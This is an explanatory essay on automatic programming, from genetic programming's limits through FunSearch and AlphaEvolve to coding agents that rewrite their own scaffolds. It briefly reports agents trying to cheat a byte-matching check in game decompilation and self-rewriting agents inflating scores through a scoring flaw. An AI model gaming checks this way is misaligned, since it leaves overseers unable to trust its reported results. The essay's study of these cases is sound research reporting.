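Useless code explains only some of the changes that have no effect. Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, studied what happens when something does change deep inside a large program. He evolved ten programs for 1,000 generations each to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The resulting programs had between 771 and 131,159 nodes.

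He then ran the programs again. At every node, on each of 20 tests, he replaced the value the program had just computed with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed. He did this 9,743,720 times, and 99.7% of the answers stayed the same. Adding 1 to the value instead gave almost identical results.

This happens because most operations lose information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so later steps can't tell which one the program computed. Multiplying by zero removes all trace of the other number. Langdon's programs could also look up their own earlier answers, with a default value for invalid requests, and changing one invalid request into another made no difference. Each level between a change and the output gives the change another chance to disappear. He found that between 18% and 28% of the remaining effects were lost at each level, which adds up quickly:

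| Levels between the change and the output | Effects that survive at 18% loss per level | Effects that survive at 28% loss per level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 19% |
| 10 | 14% | 4% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.005% |

The 99.7% figure comes from unusually bloated programs. In the smallest program, adding 1 affected at least one test at 7.5% of the places Langdon tried, compared with 0.03% in a program with 53,305 nodes. But bloat can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in programs that never evolved. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (2022) describes random formulas with 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications, in which changes deep in the formula seldom changed the score, even with 1,501 tests.

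Human-written software behaves similarly, though less dramatically. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon made random changes to an image-processing program written in C. More than 53% of the altered versions compiled and produced the same output as the original, and almost no change more than 30 nested functions deep had any external effect.

In both AM and genetic programming, the share of useful edits falls as programs grow, but for different reasons. A small edit usually broke AM's longer definitions, whereas large evolved programs are often so robust that a small edit usually does nothing. A system that looks for edits that don't crash the program would therefore help AM but do almost nothing for Langdon's programs.

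Langdon suggests making changes near the output, where tests can detect them. That alone would leave a large mass of deeper code that never adapts, so he also suggests building programs like a sponge, with many shallow parts in direct contact with the tests. Programmers do something similar when they test small components separately. This design would also provide the kind of partial credit that Simon's second watchmaker got from his stable units, as long as someone can say what each part should do.

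### Populations and harmless changes

Genetic programming has some advantages over AM. AM followed one agenda, so a run of poor choices could use up its time. Genetic programming uses a population, so it can explore thousands of different programs at once and combine them, as it did with the two halves of the octal formula.

Harmless changes can also help a search escape a local optimum. If an improvement needs two edits and one of them is harmless, that edit can spread through the population by chance, leaving only one more to make. *Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems* describes an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Part of each genome had no effect on the organism but often held a spare copy of important connections, so they were still available if a mutation changed the active part. At generation 65, a new strategy appeared that combined two earlier ones.

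*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 30% of random changes to source code do no harm, a rate comparable to that seen in some biological systems. Biologists think this robustness helps evolution by letting it explore more widely without fatal results. Le Goues and colleagues consider it an open question why software shares this property and what effect it has.

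The ideal seems to lie between AM's fragility and the dead weight in Langdon's programs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) illustrates the fragile extreme. A language model wrote out the program needed to build its own successor, over three generations of 20 offspring each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 had fatal mistakes, because almost every character in the program was necessary. When the researchers added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer copies but never executes, a mistake in a comment survived and passed to all the offspring. Mutations could then be inherited, but a change in a comment can't improve anything unless it later becomes working code.

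Researchers can also choose better mutations. In *Biological insights on grammar-structured mutations improve fitness and diversity*, Tiso, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) made mutations frequent where they expected a small effect and rare where they expected a large one. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* reports that biasing mutations towards simple results helped the search find regular patterns faster and also produced modules. Modules could raise the limit a great deal, as DreamCoder's library did, but the largest patterns in that experiment were grids of only 16 by 16 bits. Langdon saw no sign of reusable building blocks in his very long runs. Populations, harmless changes and better mutations make genetic programming a stronger search method than AM's, but they haven't yet produced a program that meets Yampolskiy's standard.

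### Why did life not stop at single cells?

The best reason to doubt that the ceiling is permanent is Hall's own observation that evolution did not stall at single-celled life. He thought people could probably adapt for software whatever technique evolution uses to keep its search manageable.

The numbers Yampolskiy quotes suggest that evolution does have such a technique. If 10^31 cells divide every million seconds for three billion years, they produce about 10^42 new cells. DNA has four bases, so if each new cell had tested a different sequence, together they would have covered every sequence up to about 70 bases long. The same estimate puts a typical cell's DNA at about a million bases. Evolution had vastly more resources than any computer, but those resources alone don't come close to explaining its success.

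The mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to prove that random mutation achieves more when it builds on earlier success. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) explains that in his model, a program's expected complexity after *t* random mutations is at least the cube root of *t*, once *t* is large enough. At that rate, reaching 100 bits takes about a million mutations, whereas guessing 100 bits at random takes about 10^30 attempts. But each mutation in this model is itself a program that can rewrite the whole evolving program, and selection depends on knowing whether each new version will ever stop running. No computer can decide that in general, so the model is encouraging but can't be used as a practical method.

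Our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but gives little evidence of how likely that was. Yampolskiy quotes an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligent beings will always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens. Life also remained almost entirely single-celled for more than a billion years, and an observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that evolution had stalled.

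Another difference is that nobody specified what evolution had to produce. Organisms only have to reproduce, whether or not they become more complex, and each species changes the conditions for others, so new problems keep appearing. A genetic programming system usually has one target and a fixed set of tests, and once a program passes them, nothing favours further complexity.

Some researchers have tried to imitate natural evolution more closely with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* contrasts them with ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which tend to produce solutions of limited complexity. *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* explains that these programs store more and more information about their environment as they adapt to it. But a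 simple environment that never changes contains a limited amount of information for them to store. This resembles the limit Achille and Soatto found on learning from problems with a simple source.

Hall's analogy is therefore a good argument that evolutionary search does not always stall where AM did. It is a much weaker argument that the technique will transfer to programming, where people want a particular result and have to specify it. Evolution may owe much of its success to the way genes build organisms and to a changing environment, and ordinary genetic programming lacks both.

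### Evolving the method of evolution

Biological evolution has changed some of the mechanisms that produce variation. Many have stayed the same for billions of years, but others differ between organisms. In ordinary genetic programming, a person designs the crossover and mutation methods. These methods are programs too, so a system could in principle evolve better ones.

In a 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using evolution to search for better programs, a higher level to search for better ways to evolve them, and further levels to improve that search in turn. If it worked, this would be recursive self-improvement. He called it a "meta-meta-meta...-hook" in the thesis title.

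The obvious difficulty is the amount of computation required. One full PushGP run tests about 1.2 million programs, so judging 1,000 breeding methods by one run each would take about 1.2 billion tests. Adding another level of the same size would take more than a trillion. A single run is also a poor measure of a breeding method when only a few per cent of runs succeed.

Autoconstructive evolution avoids separate levels by having each program produce its own children. Lee Spector and his colleagues designed Push, the language that PushGP uses, partly for this purpose. Their early systems could solve only easy problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2 from examples. Spector, McPhee and colleagues, in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), described a stronger one called AutoDoG, which works as follows:

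1. Run each program on the tests, then use lexicase selection to choose two parents.
2. Run one parent again, this time with the code of both parents available as data.
3. Let its instructions copy, delete, rearrange or randomly replace pieces of that code. The result is the child.
4. Run the child several times to see what offspring it would produce. Accept it only if they differ from the child and from each other, and some differ from it by larger amounts than others.
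5. If the child fails this check, try a new random program in its place. If that fails too, use an empty program.

Without the check, a fairly good program that made perfect copies of itself would soon fill the population, and evolution would stop.

The harder problem was to print text with every space replaced by a line break, and to count the characters that aren't spaces. AutoDoG solved it in about 5% to 10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier systems with human-designed methods. Spector and colleagues saw AutoDoG's result as a step forward, because previous autoconstructive systems had not solved anything as hard. They wrote that those systems "did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement", and that they did not know which of AutoDoG's features explained the improvement.

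They also compared one successful run of each kind. In the ordinary run, the difference between parents and children stayed below about 200 edits after the first few generations. In the AutoDoG run, most differences were small, but some reached nearly 2,500 edits, and the differences fell into distinct groups, as if several methods of reproduction were competing. The winning program descended from a random program that AutoDoG had added at generation 91 after another program failed the check. That random program's descendants kept changing how they reproduced, and some steadily grew longer.

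This is fairly good evidence, though from only one run, that the methods of reproduction changed, but not that they improved. The researchers could have tested for improvement by comparing methods from the end of a run with those from the beginning on a new problem, but they reported no such test. AutoDoG also did worse than the methods people had designed. EURISKO's rule against changing AND to OR was small, but it is a clearer case of a system learning to make better changes to itself.

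### How far the causes are the same

Hall was right that the size of the search space limits both AM and genetic programming. Both make small changes to code with little information about which ones will help, and the share of useful changes falls as the programs get longer. Both also depend on people for the original building blocks and a way to judge the results. AutoDoG and EURISKO could change their own methods, but neither gained enough from this to overcome the problem.

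Genetic programming often stalls for different reasons than AM did, so "exactly the same" is wrong. AM slowed down when its edits began to break things and its heuristics no longer suited the subject. Genetic programming has hardly any heuristics to outgrow, and it often stalls because its tests give no partial credit or its changes have no visible effect. The comparison with EURISKO is even weaker, because there is no good record of a general decline in EURISKO's results.

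The most promising remedies are similar. Lenat's group broke EURISKO's heuristics into small pieces, which made useful edits more common, and Langdon wants programs made of shallow parts that tests can reach. Smaller parts make it easier to change a program and see the result, but they don't help a system guess which change to try. In standard genetic programming, that choice is still mostly random.

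## What changed when language models learned to write code?

Standard genetic programming makes random changes to programs, and the automatic programming systems of the 1980s had only the knowledge that people entered by hand. Language models helped with both problems because they learn from an enormous amount of human text and code. Developers train a model to predict what comes next in that material. The model then writes a program by predicting the next few characters, adding them to what is already there, and repeating.

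Suppose a model is writing a function that converts octal digits to an ordinary number, and has written "total = total ×" so far. People have written many functions like this, and the base nearly always comes next, so the model gives 8 a very high probability. A random search would try 8 no more often than any other symbol. Guidance like the model's makes it possible to find long programs, and it works for many subjects without anyone writing heuristics for each.

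The same training supplies much of the everyday knowledge that makes a short request possible. Barstow's group had to learn from specialists that silt is essentially ground-up quartz, whereas a model can acquire this fact from a geology textbook in its training data. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, a page of instructions for one program-writing system, advises users to leave out documentation for standard libraries, because the model already has that knowledge, and to include documentation for specialized or private software. This advice is a fair guide to the limits of a model's knowledge.

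### From Codex to coding agents

OpenAI's Codex, the 2021 model behind the first GitHub Copilot, had extra training on public code. OpenAI tested it by having it write 164 short functions from brief English descriptions. Its first attempt was correct for 28.8% of the functions, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 70.2%. Codex could often write a correct program but not identify it among its attempts, so running the programs to check them was an obvious next step.

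A coding agent joins a language model to ordinary code, called a scaffold, that lets the model read files, run programs and act on the results. The agent edits a program, runs the tests, reads any error message and tries again. In genetic programming, a nearly correct program that crashes usually gets only a bad score, but an agent can use the error message, which often names the line that failed, to find the mistake.

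Checking along the way also shortens the search. In the earlier example, a guide that was right 90% of the time needed 1.4 billion tries to write 200 symbols correctly. If an agent can test the program after every 20 symbols and redo only the part that failed, it needs about 8 tries for each of the ten parts, or roughly 80 in all. Real programs rarely divide so neatly, but the same effect is why tests can help so much even when the model stays the same.

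By early 2026, agents could write a complete program from a page or two of English. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent and asked for an implementation in one file. The result worked without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote another working agent. This was reproduction without improvement. The specification described only the scaffold, and both agents relied on an existing language model for the difficult part. The experiment failed with earlier or smaller models.

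Monperrus also describes a much larger project at OpenAI, in which three to seven engineers used agents to build a million-line program in five months, without writing any of the code by hand. That is at most about three person-years. In 2007, Omohundro quoted the standard estimate for a program of this length as 142 people working for three years, or 426 person-years. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and agents may need more lines than people do, but these factors are unlikely to explain most of a hundredfold difference.

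Agents can now also design algorithms for problems that specialized software had failed to solve. *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (Rybin, November 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model on open problems from public collections, such as finding the best schedule under many constraints. Rybin told a single agent to design its own algorithms and to prove how good its answers were. The agent averaged about half an hour per problem and did better than human-designed software. Rybin chose the problems himself and let the agent search the internet, and a few of the solutions were already in the literature. The agent also used existing open-source solvers for parts of the work, as a human expert would.

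### FunSearch

Some researchers kept genetic programming's population of programs and its scoring, but had a language model propose the changes. The best-known early example is FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on several open problems.

One was the cap set problem. Its two-dimensional version has nine points, each labelled with two digits from 0, 1 and 2. The task is to choose as many points as possible without any three of them adding up to a multiple of 3 in both places. The points 00, 01, 10 and 11 satisfy this rule. Adding 22 would break it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in each place. Four points is the maximum in two dimensions, but nobody knows the maximum beyond six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and far too many possible sets to try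 them all.

FunSearch looked for a program that builds a good set, instead of searching through the sets themselves. The researchers wrote a simple skeleton that repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority, as long as it doesn't break the rule. FunSearch had to evolve only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. It worked as follows:

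1. Pick two programs from the population, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Show both to the language model, with the better one second, and ask for the next version.
3. Run the new program and score it by the size of the set it builds.
4. Discard the program if it crashes, takes too long or breaks the rule. Otherwise add it to the population.

FunSearch also divided the population into separate "islands" so that one fairly good program couldn't take over the whole population. From time to time it cleared the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from one of the surviving islands.

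FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Because the result was a short program, the researchers could read it and work out how the set was constructed. On a related problem, they noticed that the evolved program treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They used this symmetry to find larger constructions, which gave the biggest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow.

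FunSearch took about a million samples from its language model to get these results. A single PushGP run tests about 1.2 million programs and often fails to solve a beginner's programming exercise. The problems are too different for a direct comparison, but FunSearch clearly didn't succeed by testing vastly more candidates. Much of the computation had gone into training the model beforehand.

### AlphaEvolve

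Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, extended this method to longer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it evolves | one function | a whole file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Time to test one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
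| Benefit from a better language model | none | better results |

AlphaEvolve prompts the model with a current program, some earlier ones, their scores and any background the user provides. The model usually outputs a set of edits, which may change several distant parts of the file at once. This can help the search escape a local optimum where two edits help only in combination, because the model was trained on similar combinations of changes.

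The user still has to write the scoring function. AlphaEvolve can start with easy tests and run those that need more computation only on programs that pass. It can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues recognize as a limitation that the need for automatic scoring rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

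Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. One of its new algorithms multiplies two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method, a small saving that mathematicians had not found in 56 years.

AlphaEvolve also improved software that Google was already using. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that a year later Google was regularly using the system to design its AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months.

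The result closest to self-improvement is that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models, including those AlphaEvolve relies on. A kernel is a small piece of code that the computer runs extremely often. This one multiplies matrices, and AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved only that much. Brooks had made the same argument about speeding up coding.

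### Was blind variation the cause of the old ceiling?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve kept most of genetic programming, including the population, the fitness function and selection. The main change was replacing random edits with a language model's suggestions. Their success is good evidence that random edits were an important cause of genetic programming's earlier limits, but the researchers also chose problems with very informative scores. A cap set with 500 points is better than one with 490, for instance, whereas many programming exercises give no such partial credit.

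In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested how much the evolutionary part contributes. Their random baseline was a set of independent attempts by a trained language model at nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. It matched AlphaEvolve on two problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, on eight. They suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who put the problems into a form that made them easy to search.

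That is a plausible explanation for these problems, but evolution still seems to help on harder ones. Random sampling did not match AlphaEvolve on the other seven. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the original paper, notes that results worsened significantly when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and kept asking the model to improve the initial program. Results also worsened when they used only small language models.

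FunSearch is a partial exception, since larger models did not improve its results. Its functions were only 10 to 20 lines long, so a small model may already have guided the search well enough. AlphaEvolve wrote much longer programs and did benefit from better models, as the arithmetic of search would predict.

A more direct test would give random mutation the same skeletons, scores and number of attempts as the language model. Until someone runs this test on a wide range of problems, it will be hard to say exactly how much of the earlier limit on performance came from random mutation. For long programs, much of it probably did, since random edits to them rarely produce anything worth selecting.

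### Rebuilding old games

Some of the clearest evidence from 2026 comes from hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games. A published game usually contains only machine instructions, which are very hard for people to read. In "matching decompilation", hobbyists write new source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. This reverses what a Fortran compiler does, and for many games it used to take years.

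The original game completely specifies what the new source code must compile to, so nobody has to foresee every strange case. A computer can compare the two versions byte by byte. Hobbyists can also match one function at a time and confirm each match before finishing the rest, as in Herbert Simon's example of a safe whose dials each click when set correctly.

Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes how quickly agents improved at this. Models from early 2026 could already use the community's tools without instructions, but they were expensive and people had to tidy up a lot of their code. Later models, especially GPT-6 Astra, were cheaper, worked for longer and wrote more natural code. Luke Street, who ran the progress-tracking site decomp.dev, called them "exceptionally good permuters". A permuter randomly changes source code to look for a closer match, so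 language models were replacing blind variation here.

Even this specification didn't include everything the hobbyists wanted. Many source programs compile to the same machine code, and without guidance the models often produced one that the original developers would never have written. On a project to decompile *Modern Warfare 2*, agents tried to cheat the byte-by-byte check, much as EURISKO's H59 had got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

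In October 2026, Street announced he was closing the public index and leaderboard. According to GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, he accepted that AI could greatly speed up the work when people guided it and reviewed the code. But he said decompilation was primarily for research, to understand how the games worked, and people were now using AI just to raise the percentage on the progress meter. The percentage was a reasonable measure of understanding only while people had to understand the code to raise it.

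A program can now also serve as a specification for people who want to copy it without its developers' permission. The Spanish studio Digital Sun canceled a large public test of its game *ReVamp*. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026) reports that the studio feared someone would use AI to copy the game and sell the copy before the original was finished.

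### A new algorithm for spanning trees

The games show what agents can do when the answer already exists. But in November 2026, a language model supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that researchers had sought for decades.

The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of connections that joins every point in a network. Suppose a road between towns A and B costs 2, one between B and C costs 3, and one between A and C costs 4. The cheapest network uses the first two roads and costs 5. A simple method is to consider the roads from cheapest to most expensive and keep each one that joins places not yet connected.

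Sorting the roads in a large network takes more than linear time, meaning that doubling the number of roads more than doubles the work. Researchers had a linear-time method that relied on random choices. The best method without random choices was slower by a slowly growing factor, which never exceeds about 4 for any network of practical size. Nobody had managed to remove this factor, and lecture notes from the University of Alberta still listed the question as an open problem in autumn 2025.

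In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song answered the question of whether a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then verified, simplified and clarified the work. Aaronson adds that his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem.

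The practical gain is small because the old factor was already nearly constant. The result matters more as an example of automatic programming. In 1972, Feldman described the field's goal as having computers design algorithms, and a model has now designed one that human experts had failed to find.

This problem also lacked the automatic scorer that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on. Tests can show that an algorithm is fast on particular networks, but only a proof can show that it takes linear time on all of them. A language model can therefore make progress on some problems where test scores alone would provide very little guidance for a search, although in this case people still checked the proof.

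### What remains of the specification problem?

Most requests for software lack the fairly clear standard of success that all of these tasks had. A model that has to write a program for a cash machine can supply the usual screens and handle many of the usual errors, because people have written about them. But it can't work out from general knowledge where a particular bank keeps its passwords, or how much that bank will pay for a faster response. An agent might find some of this in the bank's existing code, but it has to ask about the rest or make assumptions.

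Monperrus suggests finding such gaps by having two models separately write a program from the same specification. The user then compares how the programs behave. If one octal function accepts a minus sign and the other rejects it, the specification needs to say which is correct. Models can now write both versions in minutes. But models trained on similar text may make the same wrong assumption, and then the comparison won't reveal it.

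Sometimes users don't know what they want until they see the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions so that the system would produce valid ones. Google DeepMind had set up most of its own mathematical experiments within hours, so getting a scoring function right can take months even when writing the first version is quick.

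One of Rybin's tests shows how a precise request can leave out the real purpose. He gave the agent a small image-recognition network and asked it to minimize a formula that measured the network's errors on a set of training images. The agent got every training image right, but the network recognized only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a network trained in the normal way. Rybin had deliberately presented the task as a mathematical problem, so the agent did what he asked, but the result would have disappointed someone who wanted a useful network.

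Language models have therefore solved much of the problem of missing common knowledge, which Rich and Waters considered so serious. They have also made it easy to build a first version and correct it, so starting with a vague request is more reasonable than it was in the 1980s. But much of what Hopper called analysis is still left to people, who have to decide what the program is for and notice when it does something else.

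### Secretaries, truck drivers and programmers

Programming turned out to be one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well, contrary to two earlier predictions. Hall had forecast that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", and Manna and Waldinger had predicted that programming would be among the last kinds of skilled work that AI did well.

Hall presented his forecast as an extrapolation from current practice, and in 2007 that practice gave little reason to expect anything else. In the same passage, he also thought that a properly structured AI could be a better programmer than a person of otherwise similar ability. He missed how much a system could learn from code that people had already written. It also helps that a computer can run a program and report many of its mistakes within seconds.

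The forecast about secretaries was more reasonable, since the models that write code can also draft letters and summarize documents. Truck driving is harder to compare, because it depends on different systems and a mistake can kill someone.

Hall put Steinberg's point about real-world knowledge in a footnote, but it was a reason to doubt the order Hall predicted. A good secretary needs much of the same knowledge to follow a brief instruction, so a machine that knew enough for office work would also have overcome one of the main obstacles to automatic programming.

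## Do coding agents that rewrite their own code keep improving?

A coding agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can repair other people's software can also edit its own. It might give itself a better tool for changing files, a new prompt, or a routine that tries a problem several times and keeps the best answer. In the main experiments so far, agents have changed how they use the language model but not the model itself, mostly because training a new one takes far more computation than editing the scaffold.

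### What counts as an improvement?

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as improving itself only if it changes part of itself, keeps the change, uses it in later work and does better as a result. By this standard, AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs for its users, is only solving tasks. The paper recommends comparing the changed agent with a frozen copy of the old one, on new tasks and under the same conditions. Otherwise, the gain may come from extra attempts or familiarity with the tests.

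Monperrus's experiment, in which an agent wrote a new agent from its own 926-word specification, doesn't meet this standard either. Monperrus checked both agents by hand and found that they met the specification. But nothing in the process favoured a better agent over an equally good one, so this was reproduction, much like a compiler compiling its own source code.

The specification plays the same role as the description in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. An agent can rebuild itself from the specification any number of times, but Monperrus concludes that improving the agent means improving the specification. A language model wrote the original specification, so a model could presumably revise it too, but the experiment provided no way to judge whether a revision was better.

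### The Gödel machine

One way to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement is to require a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1987 thesis had proposed evolving the methods of evolution, described a system that does this, the Gödel machine, in 2003. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it would rewrite its own code once its proof searcher had proved that the rewrite increases expected utility, meaning its average future score. As long as the facts it reasoned from were correct, a Gödel machine would not make the kind of edit that broke EURISKO whenever it changed its main control loop.

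Nobody has built a practical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, such proofs are impossible in practice for changes to an AI system. For example, a tool for running tests seems sure to help a coding agent, but whether it does depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. No theory of language models exists that could be used to prove such effects in advance. A machine that required proof would therefore reject nearly every useful change to a modern agent.

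Most self-rewriting agents use tests. They make a change, try the new version on some tasks, and use the results to decide what to build on. This is practical, but it means they can accept harmful changes.

### An improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each candidate improver by the average quality of its solutions to a test problem, and used the highest-scoring one for the next round.

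The test problem was to find a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions was odd, and a few labels were wrong. The solution had to label new strings, so guessing would score 50%. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the original improver's solutions scored about 61%. The average score over five runs rose during the first one to three rounds, though single runs sometimes got worse. One improver produced after ten rounds kept its three best solutions and adjusted how exploratory its requests to the model were, based on what had worked so far.

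Weaker models made the improver worse on average. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. One change it proposed was to replace pieces of text at random, with a low probability for each line. This did little damage to short solutions but broke the improver, which was longer. In other runs, the selected improver returned every program unchanged, so no further improvement was possible. Scores fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

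The loop was the same each time, so whether self-improvement started depended on the language model. This looks like von Neumann's threshold, below which each machine builds a simpler one, but three models are too few to locate it.

Coding agents that rewrite their own code sometimes raise the score without doing the task better. In one case, a flaw in the scoring code gave a program an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

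### Agents that edit their own tools

Later experiments used more realistic software. Many tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and must change the code so that tests it hasn't seen pass.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version of the agent so far looked through the records of earlier versions, chose an improvement and added it to its own code. Half of each version's score came from success on the tasks, and the rest from speed and cost. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a best of 53%.

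Some of this gain came from fixing a weak first version. That version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote tools for changing just a part. The agent had only five minutes per problem, so slow editing lowered its score. Robeyns and colleagues say that the time limit probably made the starting score lower than the model was capable of, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing.

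The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of always building on the best one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Show a separate language model the record of a task that the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten tasks, then on more if it does well.
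5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The rule for choosing parents can favour weaker agents because it gives an agent less weight the more working offspring it has. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has no working offspring gets 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a cheaper run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the code were sensible but fairly ordinary, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file and make several attempts before choosing one.

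The archive was essential. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the SWE-bench score reached only 23%, because one bad change made every later change harder. When they kept the archive but always used the best agent as the parent, the score reached 39.7%. Two of the winning agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents. These results support Finney's idea that a self-improver can get stuck at a local optimum, at least for this kind of system.

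### Finding better changes

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents based on each agent's whole branch of descendants, not just its own score, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search but gave the agent more evidence for each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failure. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt alongside another branch's agent's attempt at the same task.

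Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why comparing failed tasks could help. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty, and the agent repairs the fault 80% of the time if it picks the right part. If it picks a part at random, its chance of success is 8%. If the same fault also caused a second task to fail, and the two tasks have only two parts in common, the agent can choose between those two, and its chance rises to 40%. The model assumes that the comparison narrows the search. When Liu and colleagues removed that assumption from their simulation, the advantage disappeared.

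They tested the method with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, allowing 200 task attempts and 24 edits. The score on 60 SWE-bench tasks rose from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 73.3%, a difference of only three tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The SWE-bench run took about 96 hours on eight graphics processors, and the Polyglot run took about 40.

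The Polyglot advantage is large, but it is hard to tell which kind of evidence produced it. The score was 74.6% without comparisons between branches and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison, scored between the two, so differences of a few points may be chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they were able to do few repeat runs.

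*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without using test scores. In each generation, ELITE proposes seven improvements and makes each one in a separate copy of the current agent. It discards copies that fail basic checks, such as whether the code runs. Then it reads the remaining copies and writes a new agent that combines the changes that work together. If the new agent fails a stricter set of checks, ELITE keeps the old one.

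In one generation, one copy of the agent began reporting failed commands but got stuck on commands with very long output. Another copy could read the long output but didn't report failures. Combining the two produced an agent that did both, while keeping only the better copy would have lost one of these improvements.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, ELITE with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the average score from 60.0% to 85.6% in ten generations. Each run took about five hours and cost $8. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines did slightly better from the same start, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but they cost $45 and $30 and needed about 800 task attempts each.

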